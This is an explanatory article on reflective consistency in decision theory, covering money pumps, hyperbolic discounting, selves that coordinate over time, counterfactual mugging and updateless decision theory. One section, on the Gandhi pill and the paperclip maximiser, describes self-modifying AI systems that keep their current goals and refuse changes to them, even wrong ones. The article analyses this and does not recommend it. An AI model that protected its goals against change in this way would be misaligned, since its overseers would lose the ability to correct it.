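# Reflective consistency in AI agents: how present, future and counterfactual selves can act as one agent

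## What reflective consistency and coherence mean

An agent is anything that weighs options and acts on the result, such as a person or a computer program that pursues a goal. It is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its way of making decisions after examining it. People seldom face this choice in a pure form, because they change their habits slowly and cannot rewrite their brains. A program that can edit its own code or build its own successor does face it, so much of the work on reflective consistency comes from research on artificial intelligence.

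An agent that acts over time makes choices at many moments, with different information at each. A temporal instance is the agent at one of those moments. Tuesday's instance may make a plan that Wednesday's instance would rather drop, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to change how it decides. A similar problem arises with counterfactual selves, the agents it would have been had it observed something else.

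### Preferences, utility and belief

An agent that prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday judges Bangkok more desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think a preference is this kind of judgement, which explains a choice and is not simply the choice itself. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare every pair of options. They are transitive if an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.

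A ranking leaves open how much better one option is than the next. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure this with lotteries. Offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, then adjust the odds until it no longer cares which it gets. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4, because the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. That weighted sum is the lottery's expected utility. In general, for an option X with possible outcomes o,

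EU(X) = Σ P(o | X) · u(o),

and an agent maximises expected utility if it picks the option with the highest sum. The scale itself is arbitrary: utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for the three cities would describe the same preferences as 0, 3/4 and 1. The numbers record what one agent wants and how strongly, relative to the other things it wants. Whether it ought to want them is a separate matter.

The probabilities in the formula are the agent's beliefs. A prior is the probability the agent gives to something before seeing the evidence. Suppose the agent has a closed bag of balls and gives a prior of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses, "all the balls are red" and "half the balls are red". It then draws a red ball. The probability of drawing red was 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second. Multiplying each by its prior gives 1/2 and 1/4, a ratio of 2 to 1, so the agent now gives the first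 hypothesis a probability of 2/3. Revising probabilities in this way is called updating on evidence, or conditionalisation.

### Coherence and the money pump

An agent's choices are coherent when no series of them leaves it worse off by its own standards. The simplest way to be incoherent is to have circular preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He owns C and has $100. He pays $1 to swap C for B, another dollar to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He preferred each computer to the one he gave up, yet he now has C again and only $97. A dealer could repeat the same trades with him. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed this "money pump" argument in 1955.

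A sensible person can have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar in both cases. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Each preference is reasonable enough on its own, but together they form a cycle.

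Alex did not know which offers were coming. An agent that knows the dealer's whole plan can reason backwards from the last offer, and Gustafsson shows that this defeats the simplest money pump. Suppose the agent holds A and expects to be offered C for A, then B for C, then A for B at a small fee. It can see that it would accept the last offer. Accepting the second would therefore leave it with A less the fee, which it likes less than C. So it takes C, refuses the second offer, and loses nothing.

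But the dealer can rearrange the offers. Suppose he first offers to leave the agent with A and go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A less the fee, and if the fee is small enough, the agent pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it cannot count on its later instances to refuse, since they have the same circular preferences.

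Arguments of this type apply to more than circular preferences. Gustafsson uses them to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, and comes close to defending a fourth condition, continuity. Together, these four conditions imply that an agent maximises expected utility. In 1993, Brian Skyrms used a related argument about how agents should update their beliefs. An agent that plans to revise its beliefs by a rule other than conditionalisation will accept a sure loss in specially built sequences of choices. Philosophers disagree about how much these arguments oblige a rational agent to do.

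### Three properties that come apart

In Gustafsson's dealer example, the agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. Outside such examples preferences shift, so dynamic consistency matters too. An agent is dynamically consistent if its later selves carry out the plan its earlier self made, without being forced to. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* describes a man who decides on Tuesday that if he buys whisky on Wednesday, he should leave it until the weekend, however tempted he is. On Wednesday he buys it and drinks it at once. Neither day's preferences need be circular, so he can be coherent on both days and still be dynamically inconsistent. The usual cause is a preference that reverses as a reward gets closer.

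An agent can change its mind without being reflectively inconsistent. For example, someone might think smoking is worth the money, then learn that it causes lung cancer and stop. They have updated on evidence, and their earlier self would have agreed with stopping had they known about the risk.

The words "without being forced to" matter as well. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He gets home only because he is tied up. By his own standards it would have been better to sail past unbound, but his later self would not have gone along with that plan.

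Conversely, an agent can be dynamically consistent but incoherent. Suppose Alex knows on Monday that three swaps are coming, and he writes down that he will accept each one he likes. On Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, his later selves follow this plan exactly, and he ends up $3 poorer.

Reflective consistency is different again, and is usually illustrated by an agent playing against its own copy. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe two identical programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that follows causal decision theory rates each action only by what that action causes. Its choice cannot affect the copy's choice, so it treats the probability that the copy cooperates as a fixed number p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is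 worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. The copy reasons identically, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have received if both had cooperated.

This agent's preferences are not circular, and its arithmetic is correct. But suppose it learns, the day before, that someone will copy it and have it play against the copy. Any edit to its code today would carry over into both programs. By its own causal reckoning, a program that cooperates with its copy is worth 2 and its present program is worth 1, so it would rather be the program that cooperates. It is therefore coherent but not reflectively consistent. This result depends on the timing, because once the copy has been made, the same agent would want its own half of the pair to defect. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* generalises the point, saying that on many problems a causal decision-maker would choose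 to imitate one that treats its decision as the output of a computation that may be running in several places.

Many decision theorists still hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, because it gets the agent more than cooperating would, whatever the copy does. If they are right, an agent can decide rationally and yet have good reason to become one that decides differently, so a failure of reflective consistency would not by itself show that the agent had made a mistake.

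An agent can also pass the reflective test because it wrongly predicts its own behavior. A naive Ulysses, for example, expects to hear the Sirens' song and sail on. He examines how he decides and finds nothing to change, so he doesn't have himself tied to the mast, and he never gets home. An agent's judgment of how it decides can be no better than its prediction of what it will do as a result.

People understandably confuse the three properties. The first two coincide in the ideal case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent which reasons ahead can plan on any path it judges best at the outset only if it maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation. Critics object both to his notion of dynamic consistency and to his assumption about how agents reason ahead. The terms also come from different fields. "Dynamic inconsistency"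 comes from the economics of choice over time, where Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the idea in 1977 to explain why governments abandon policies they announced in good faith. Coherence and the money pump come from the philosophy of decision. The "reflective" terms come from researchers who asked what a machine would do if it could rewrite itself, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California.

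### The pill that Gandhi refuses

Researchers who study self-modifying AI usually ask whether an agent would keep a particular trait if it could remove it. If it would, the trait is reflectively stable. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes this from reflective consistency with the example of a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility clears a set threshold. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, so in a loose sense it is reflectively consistent. But it will also approve of building a maximiser if it expects the maximiser's results to clear the threshold, so satisficing is not reflectively stable.

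The best-known example of a stable trait concerns Gandhi, and the LessWrong article *preference stability* gives the reasoning in full. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. He knows what the pill does, so he expects that he would murder people if he took it. His dislike of murder is enough to make him refuse, so he needs no extra rule about staying true to himself.

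The argument works because Gandhi judges both futures by his present preferences. Let u be his present utility function and v the one the pill would give him. He compares the expected value of u if he keeps u with the expected value of u if he switches to v. A later self that pursues v will usually score lower on u, so he keeps u. An agent that scored each future by the utility function it would have then would instead compare the expected value of u if it keeps u with the expected value of v if it switches. It would therefore take a pill that made it want something easy to get.

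Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any intelligent system would protect its goals in this way, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this claim in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives examples from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, of methods that don't meet these conditions. Model-free methods never evaluate future scenarios. Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best actions will follow, does not predict how a modification would change its later behaviour. The reward function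 must also not favour its own modification, and this condition may fail if the system learned its reward function from data. Gandhi's refusal therefore describes an agent with a certain structure, which a given AI system may lack.

### Why consistency does not vouch for values

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. If offered a similar pill that would make it stop wanting paperclips, it would refuse, because it predicts that its later self would make fewer of them. This reasoning is the same as Gandhi's and just as sound, so knowing only that an agent refused to change its values would not be enough to tell whether it was Gandhi or the maximiser.

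Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* names this situation. A property of a self-modifying AI is a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if it can take several values, and an AI with any one of them would, other things being equal, choose only designs that keep that value. Utility functions are the main example. One can expect a self-improving AI to fix faults that get in the way of its own aims, such as playing poker badly, misunderstanding general relativity or crashing on seeing a picture of a dolphin. But if an AI wants paperclips where its designers wanted human flourishing, that goal is not a fault by the AI's own standards, so it has no reason to fix it.

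Arbital extends the idea to decision theories and priors. An agent that starts with causal decision theory and rewrites itself will not necessarily end up with the same decision theory as one that started with updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. Each agent may want to keep the decision theory it has. Similarly, an agent with an unusual prior will want its successors to start from the same prior. If that prior makes it vulnerable to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets an agent to comply by promising an enormous payoff that has a tiny probability, the agent may remain vulnerable even as it becomes more intelligent.

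A respondent on the same page accepts the concept but disputes that designers must therefore get every setting right at the start. The respondent suggests that designers could build a system that defers to human judgement and adopts whatever decision theory or prior people would endorse after reflection. The objection is that a system trained to predict human judgements might learn a simple theory that fits nearly all the training cases but fails on the strange ones. The two sides disagree about how well deference would work, but agree that a wrong setting will not correct itself merely because the AI becomes more capable.

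### Why real agents only approximate the ideal

No one could run the decision procedure these definitions describe. Soares and Fallenstein think it is still worth specifying, because someone who cannot say what the best decision would be in theory is probably not ready to design practical shortcuts to it.

The first obstacle is that an agent is smaller than the world it lives in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it, let alone start with a large collection and strike out those the evidence refutes, as in the example of the bag. She also has to reason about herself, because she is made of parts that she can alter, and she needs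 some assurance that an alteration will not damage her goals. The best-developed mathematical model of an ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, resembles Alexei, and no computer could carry out its calculations.

Some departures from ideal rationality seem to matter more than others. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) compares agents that know too little with agents that sometimes choose badly given what they know. In its model, ignorance alone does not lead a self-modifying agent away from its original goal, but imperfect choice can. The damage may grow exponentially, presumably because a poor edit makes the agent worse at judging the next one. This is a theoretical result about idealised agents, but it suggests that a nearly ideal agent will not necessarily stay nearly ideal.

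Expected utility theory assumes a complete list of possible states of the world and possible outcomes, but a real agent's list omits possibilities it has never thought of. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that when an agent discovers a new possibility, it should keep the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged. Several philosophers reject even that. These gaps complicate any attempt to bind one's later selves to a plan, because a policy, strictly speaking, assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and an agent cannot assign actions to observations it has never thought of.

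## Why consistency is a coordination problem among an agent's selves

An agent that could list every possibility in advance might still not carry out its plan, because a later self makes its own choice at each step. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist R. H. Strotz asked when those later selves would follow the plan. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods and picks the schedule for consuming it that looks best today, but who can reconsider at any time. Strotz concluded that the person will generally abandon the schedule, even if his tastes and means turn out exactly as he expected.

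### How discounting reverses a preference

The cause is discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Strotz pointed out that a person can weight a date for two quite different reasons. He might value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as strong in January as on the day itself. Or he might give the champagne little weight in January merely because September is far off, and then the weight will change as September approaches. Strotz wrote the value of a consumption schedule C, as judged at time τ, as

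Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt.

Here u is the person's enjoyment at time t, including any extra enjoyment on dates such as birthdays, and λ is the weight he gives to enjoyment t − τ in the future. As time passes, u stays tied to calendar dates while λ moves forward with the present. Strotz proved that the schedule chosen at the start remains the best one at every later moment if and only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, so that each extra day of delay shrinks a benefit by the same factor. Under these weights, the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same whether the person judges it in 1956 or in 1957. With any other weights that depend only on distance in time, that ratio changes as the dates approach.

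People do not seem to discount at a constant rate. In a study that Richard Thaler published in 1981, subjects were indifferent between $15 at once and $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent, so a month's delay mattered much less to them if it was a long way off. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a hyperbola. In its simplest form, a reward of size A that is D days away has the value

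V = A / (1 + D).

Suppose an agent with this discount function can choose between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 12. The table compares how it values the two rewards as the days pass with the values given by an agent that multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay.

| Judged on | Hyperbolic: 10 on day 10 | Hyperbolic: 15 on day 12 | Constant 0.9: 10 on day 10 | Constant 0.9: 15 on day 12 |
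|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| Day 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| Day 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.15 |

The hyperbolic agent plans on day 0 to wait for the larger reward. It becomes indifferent on day 7, and by day 10 it rates the smaller reward twice as highly as the larger one, although it has learned nothing new. The agent with the constant discount factor always rates the larger reward 1.215 times as highly as the smaller one, so it waits.

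An agent with a constant discount factor is consistent but not necessarily patient. With a factor of 0.8, the 15 units would be worth 9.6 on day 10. The agent would then take the 10, as it would have planned from the beginning.

A hyperbolic curve does not always produce a reversal either. It does so only if the agent restarts the curve each day. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that an agent can discount hyperbolically just because it is unsure how likely a promised reward is to disappear before it arrives. Suppose the agent does not mind delay itself, but thinks that a reward due in D days has a 1/(1 + D) chance of still being there. On day 0 it gives the two rewards the same values as in the table. If they are still on offer on day 10, it has learned that they are more likely to last than it thought. The chance that the larger one lasts another two days is now 11/13, which makes it worth about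 12.7, so the agent waits. Its weights are attached to calendar dates, as in the birthday example, even though they look like weights on distance.

There is evidence that the preferences of people and animals between two rewards can reverse when both are delayed. In George Ainslie's experiments, many subjects preferred $50 at once to $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Researchers first found such reversals in rats and pigeons. The human data have other possible explanations, such as that people respond to how similar two options look. Most people also learn to choose consistently in most situations. The hyperbolic discount curve is therefore better evidence that preferences can reverse than that a particular person's preferences will reverse.

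### Selves that take turns in command

Strotz concluded from his result that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income, then dies, and the next eldest takes over. All of them care about the whole family, but each gives his own share the most weight when his turn comes. An eldest brother who foresees this can tie the money up in a trust or favour the brothers he likes while he is still in charge.

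The economist Thomas Schelling called the study of such conflicts "egonomics". *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) describes smokers who carry no cigarettes, so they can smoke only by begging from others. Each smoker behaves like two people competing for control. The one who wants to stay healthy is usually in charge, but the other can ruin the plan by taking over for a few minutes.

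Schelling pointed out in a later lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), that preferences can change without conflict. Someone who has just eaten breakfast has no appetite for dinner, but he can still choose a sensible dinner because he wants his evening preferences to govern his evening. Similarly, if he knows he will want to watch a film tonight, he can book a hotel room with a television. The conflict arises when he knows he will want to watch the film and for that reason asks for a room without a television. Ordinary decision theory assumes a manager who stands above the momentary selves and treats them evenly. Schelling argued that in cases of conflict there is no such manager, only a series of selves, some of whom have strong views about what the others should do.

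A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984), discussing Schelling's work, observed that negotiation often resolves disputes between people but is peculiarly difficult for selves who are never present at the same time. For example, the self who gives up smoking on Sunday can hide the cigarettes from Monday's self, but cannot hear Monday's objections or offer anything in return for compliance. Monday's self can look for the cigarettes, but cannot go back and renegotiate.

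It is also hard to say which self ought to win. Schelling describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs his crew not to cauterise the stump of his leg, but bears them no grudge afterwards. Most people side with the crew. But Schelling warns that he cannot judge the man who refuses to get out of bed impartially, because he writes only when he is awake. Strotz suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as the dates are not close. This rule favours the hyperbolic agent of day 0 over the agent of day 10, and most of the literature on planning takes that choice for granted. The agent of day 10 could fairly object that the agent of day 0 accepted a wait that a later self would have to endure.

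### Binding later selves or giving in to them

Strotz described two strategies for people who have learned to distrust their future behaviour. The first is to precommit, by removing or penalising some of their later selves' options. Strotz himself had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, though this meant forgoing some interest. The second, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

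In the earlier example, the hyperbolic agent on day 0 values the larger reward at 1.15 and the smaller at 0.91, so it would give up as much as 0.24 to bind itself to wait. Suppose instead that it cannot bind itself, and that the larger reward is useful only if the agent has bought a crate on day 0, for 0.2, to carry it. An agent that does not foresee its own reversal buys the crate, then takes the smaller reward of 10 units on day 10 and has wasted the 0.2. A consistent planner expects to take the 10 units, so it does not buy the crate. It carries out its plan exactly, but still ends up with the outcome it valued less on day 0.

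The day-0 agent wanted a later self that would wait of its own accord, and neither strategy provides one. Precommitment relies on force. Strotz thought that people use it less than one might expect because they are unsure what they will want or what chances will come up, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open. Consistent planning needs no force, but it lets whichever self is hardest to persuade make the decision. Strotz also supposed that parents and society teach children to plan as though they discounted at a constant rate, and that in some people this training changes their tastes, so they don't need to bind their later selves.

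### Why shared goals are not enough

The obvious remedy is to build an agent that discounts at a constant rate, as designers of AI systems already do routinely. Gan, Hennes and colleagues, in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, note that the usual models of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step, use a constant discount factor. All the instances of such an agent rank the possible futures in the same way, but they can still fail to cooperate because each has to predict what the others will do.

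*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a small model of this failure. The agent faces the same finite list of options at every step, and each option has a fixed utility. A history is the sequence of choices made so far. A temporal instance is a function that takes a history and returns a choice, so the agent is simply a family of such functions, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. The first instance makes the choice a₀, and after that

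aₜ = Aₜ(a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The agent's total reward is the discounted sum Σ γᵗ u(aₜ), where γ is the constant discount factor. Every instance's objective is to maximize this total.

The instances differ in their beliefs. Each has a probability distribution over the functions its successors might be, which it can use to predict the likely results of each of its options. An instance maximises reward if, given its beliefs, no other choice would do better while all the other instances stay the same. The agent is locally rational if this holds for every instance in the history that actually occurs. Local rationality is a version of Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own move, with the agent's instances as the players.

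The following numbers are an illustration. On each day the agent can choose something worth 2, 1 or 0, and γ is 0.9. Every instance follows the same rule: choose 1 if all earlier instances chose 1, and otherwise choose 0. Every instance also knows that the others follow this rule. Consider the choice on any day before anyone has deviated. An instance that conforms gets 1 today, and its successors will go on choosing 1, so the future is worth

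1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

An instance that chooses 2 gets 2 today, but all its successors then choose 0, so the total is 2. The instance therefore conforms, as does each later instance, and the agent gets 10 in total when it could have had 20 by choosing 2 every day.

No instance here is impatient, mistaken about what the others would do, or pursuing a goal of its own. The threat is effective because the instances care about the future. An agent that cared less would escape, since conforming is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is less than 2 when γ is below a half. The first instance would then rather take 2 and let its successors carry out the threat.

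The post gives a similar everyday example in Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doubts that tomorrow's Dean would use the rest to work, so he stays up late and works tonight. Tomorrow's Dean is tired and has the same doubt. Later selves may also distrust earlier ones. *On Defecting On Yourself* considers someone who is afraid of poisoned food and can test every meal at a small cost. If poisoning is rare, never testing is better than always testing. The person would most like to test just this once and never again, but a test today gives later selves no reason to believe that today was the exception. The essay concludes that the only stable patterns are to test always or never.

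### Whether the later selves would carry out the threat

The bad pattern in the illustration depends on a threat that looks hard to believe. If one instance chooses 2, its successor finds a deviation in the history, and the rule requires the successor to choose 0. But the instances after it will choose 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to obey the rule and get nothing when it could choose 2 and get 2.

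Game theorists exclude such threats with a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires every player's strategy to be a best response after every possible history, including those that never occur. In a model like this one, this standard removes every bad pattern. To see why, let w be the lowest value the agent's future can have after any history. An instance at that point could choose 2, leaving its successors a future worth at least w, so the choice would be worth at least 2 + 0.9w. If no instance can improve on its move, w must be at least 2 + 0.9w, and therefore at least 20. No future is worth more than 20, so every history leads to the best outcome.

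This objection narrows what the example can establish. If the instances share a goal and a constant discount factor, and each knows that all the others will choose well whatever has happened, they cannot get stuck. This result does not apply to the hyperbolic agent, whose instances disagree about which future is best.

Even when an agent's instances share a goal, the outcome depends heavily on what each knows about the others. The trap can hold as long as they believe that choosing 2 would be punished, even if none of them would actually punish it. Since no instance ever chooses 2, none sees what would happen next, and a false belief about it can last forever. Dean is in much the same position, because he never goes to bed early and so never finds out whether he would have worked the next day. An agent could reason its way out if it were certain that its successors were rational, that they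 were certain of the same about theirs, and so on. The LessWrong post acknowledges that its model leaves this out, since its instances have beliefs about how their successors will behave but none about what those successors believe.

The post also rejects subgame perfection as the right standard. If an agent can fix its whole pattern of behaviour at the outset, its threats are credible because it will carry them out; otherwise, it will reconsider whenever someone calls its bluff. People seem to fall somewhere in between. They take revenge, and they maintain prisons that punish more than any calculation of benefits would justify. The post conjectures, without a theorem, that a threat of endless self-punishment would be credible in an agent whose identity was complete distrust in itself. The idea fits the observation that people sometimes keep harsh rules for themselves long after the rules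 have stopped helping.

### Selves in outcomes that did not happen

An agent's later selves inherit its memory and belongings, but a counterfactual self inherits nothing, because the events that would have produced it never happened. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the standard example. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices correctly and never lies, says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

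Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs $100. An agent that had heard of the arrangement beforehand could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, but Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the deal only after the coin has landed.

This reversal resembles the hyperbolic agent's but has a different cause. The agent wants money just as much after the toss as before, but its probability for heads has fallen from a half to zero, so it no longer counts the $10,000. It updated by conditionalisation, the rule that Skyrms's argument recommends, and that alone is enough to make the tails self oppose a plan that the agent would have welcomed a minute earlier.

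Home insurance shows why the two selves cannot make a bargain. The owner whose house stays standing pays for the owner whose house burns down, and this works because one person signs the contract before knowing which owner they will be. Suppose the insurer instead asked for the premium at the end of the year, only from people who had had no fire, and without an enforceable contract. Those people would have every reason to keep their money. Omega's offer has this form. By the time the tails self has to decide, the heads self does not exist, so it cannot make a promise or pay anyone back. The two selves share only their past and the way of deciding that Omega predicts.

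One variant of the problem removes the gamble. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900. An agent that considers only the actual result refuses in both cases, because paying cannot affect what it would have done on the other result, and so it gets nothing. Unlike in Nesov's original problem, an agent that cooperates with its counterfactual self is better off however the coin lands.

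People still disagree about whether it is rational to pay in the original case. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both refuse, while updateless decision theory pays. Some readers of Nesov's post argued that anyone who wants to be the kind of person who pays must pay when the time comes, since there is no other way to be that kind of person. Others replied that the coin has already landed and there is nothing left to win. They disagree about whether a good reason for having a disposition is also a reason to act on it in the one case where doing so does no good. Nesov excluded repeated encounters because they make the question easy, since an agent that expects to meet Omega often can pay today to earn more later.

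Another reader imagined a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent assigns probability p to No-mega and 1 − p to Omega, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about one third. The usual answer is that an agent facing Omega has strong evidence for Omega and none for No-mega. But an agent that follows the plan that looked best beforehand must use the probabilities it had then, which may have been poor. The objection doesn't change the structure of the problem, but it shows that the plan is limited by the accuracy of the agent's earlier beliefs.

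The case matters for reflective consistency whether or not paying is rational. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent that was sure to follow it could rationally settle on it in advance. It formulates dynamic consistency as the principle that the choosable plans are exactly those the agent can rationally carry out. For an agent that updates on the coin, the plan to pay is choosable, but the agent can't rationally carry it out. If such an agent learned today that Omega would toss the coin tomorrow, it would give up any sum below $4,950 for an edit to its own code that made it pay, so it is not reflectively consistent, like the causal agent that expects to face its own copy.

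An agent that knows only that offers of this kind may turn up cannot write a contract for each of them, because it will learn the terms too late. Ahead of time, it can only change how it makes decisions in general, so that it treats an unforeseen offer as it would have wanted to before it knew how the offer turned out.

### What a solution has to supply

An agent's different selves need to arrive at a common plan without communicating. In the example with 2, 1 and 0, choosing 2 every day is so clearly the best pattern that any set of instances would probably find it. Real tasks seldom have one option that stands out like this, and an instance that guesses wrongly about which plan the others are following may do more harm than one with no plan.

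Each self also needs a reason to keep to the plan when doing so looks like a loss. On day 10, the hyperbolic agent has to pass up a reward it values at 10 for one it values at 5, and Nesov's agent has to hand over $100 and get nothing in return. Proposals differ mainly in whether they base this reason on a policy the agent adopts before it learns anything, a record of kept bargains of the kind Ainslie describes, or an identity the agent would betray by giving in.

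Finally, the solution must be one that a bounded agent can compute. An instance that tried to predict its successors fully would have to model what each of them believed about the next. A complete policy grows even faster than this chain of predictions, because it needs an entry for every possible history. With three options a day, there are 59,049 possible histories after ten days.

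## Choosing one policy in advance

An agent can avoid having to coordinate its selves by choosing a policy once, before it observes anything. At that point it has a single set of beliefs, and it can rank every policy by how well it expects that policy to turn out. If its later selves all carry out the highest-ranked policy, Wednesday's self doesn't need to guess what Thursday's will do, and the self who sees tails doesn't need to bargain with the self who would have seen heads.

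The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he published it in August, five months after Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code and must choose an output, given a string of bits that records all its memories and sensory data. Under most decision theories, such an agent uses the data to work out which situation it is in, then does what is best in that situation. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it uses the data only to find out which of its choices it is now making.

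The agent doesn't need to have made the plan beforehand. Suppose Omega explains its offer only after the coin has landed on tails. The tails self can still work out which policy was best given its beliefs before the toss, and follow that policy. Its earlier self would have done the same calculation and reached the same answer. This is the strongest point in favour of updateless choice, because it means the agent can handle offers that nobody foresaw and so nobody could have signed a contract for.

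Choosing one policy in advance also makes the agent reflectively consistent almost by definition. If the agent uses its prior to evaluate how it decides, it will find no policy that it expects to do better. The exception is a world that rewards agents for how they decide as well as what they do. If Omega paid a bonus to agents that choose in alphabetical order, an updateless agent would want to start choosing that way.

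### The rule

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one whose mapping from observations to actions is best by its prior beliefs. Let o be the observation, a an action, π a policy and U the agent's utility. An agent that updates picks the action a with the highest

E[U | a, o],

its expected utility given both the action and what it has seen. An updateless agent first finds the policy π* with the highest

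E[U | π],

its expected utility under the prior if it follows π. It then does π*(o). The observation matters only in this last step, where the agent looks up its action.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, spells out what the expectation contains. The agent cares about a list of computer programs, each of which stands for a world it might be in. Let E be one complete way in which all of those programs might run, and U(E) the utility of their running that way. For each policy f, a function M gives the probability M(f, E) that the programs would run that way if the agent followed f. The value of the policy is then

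EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

summed over every E. In Nesov's problem, the policy of paying on tails has two possible histories, one in which the agent loses $100 and one in which it gains $10,000, and M gives each a probability of a half. The actual result of the toss is not an input to M, so a self that has seen tails gets the same sum as one that has not.

Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" but, as McAllister points out, did not say how it works, which leaves a large gap. M has to supply probabilities for what various programs would do, including the agent itself, so the agent needs some expectation of its own behaviour to work out how to behave. LessWrong compares this with a person's knowledge that they are unlikely to walk into a wall at the next opportunity. A full statement of UDT would need a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from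 what one already knows.

The rule also changes which threats are rational. In the LessWrong article's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 4 from a theft and would lose a further 10 by taking revenge. Once Bob has stolen, revenge would only add to her loss, so subgame perfection excludes the threat. If Bob would certainly steal from someone who lets thefts go, Alice loses 4 by letting them go. With a policy of revenge, her expected loss is 14 multiplied by the probability that Bob steals anyway, so revenge is the better policy if that probability is below 2/7. An updateless Alice who judged that it was would take revenge even after the threat had failed.

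### Two copies who must choose differently

Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, did not choose a whole policy. Each instance took its own input X and picked the output Y with the highest value of

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where M gives the probabilities that would hold if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. An instance therefore kept its prior beliefs about the world, as before, but chose only its own action. Dai expected that the best overall policy would emerge from these separate choices, because all the instances run the same algorithm and each takes that into account. He then found a case where it doesn't.

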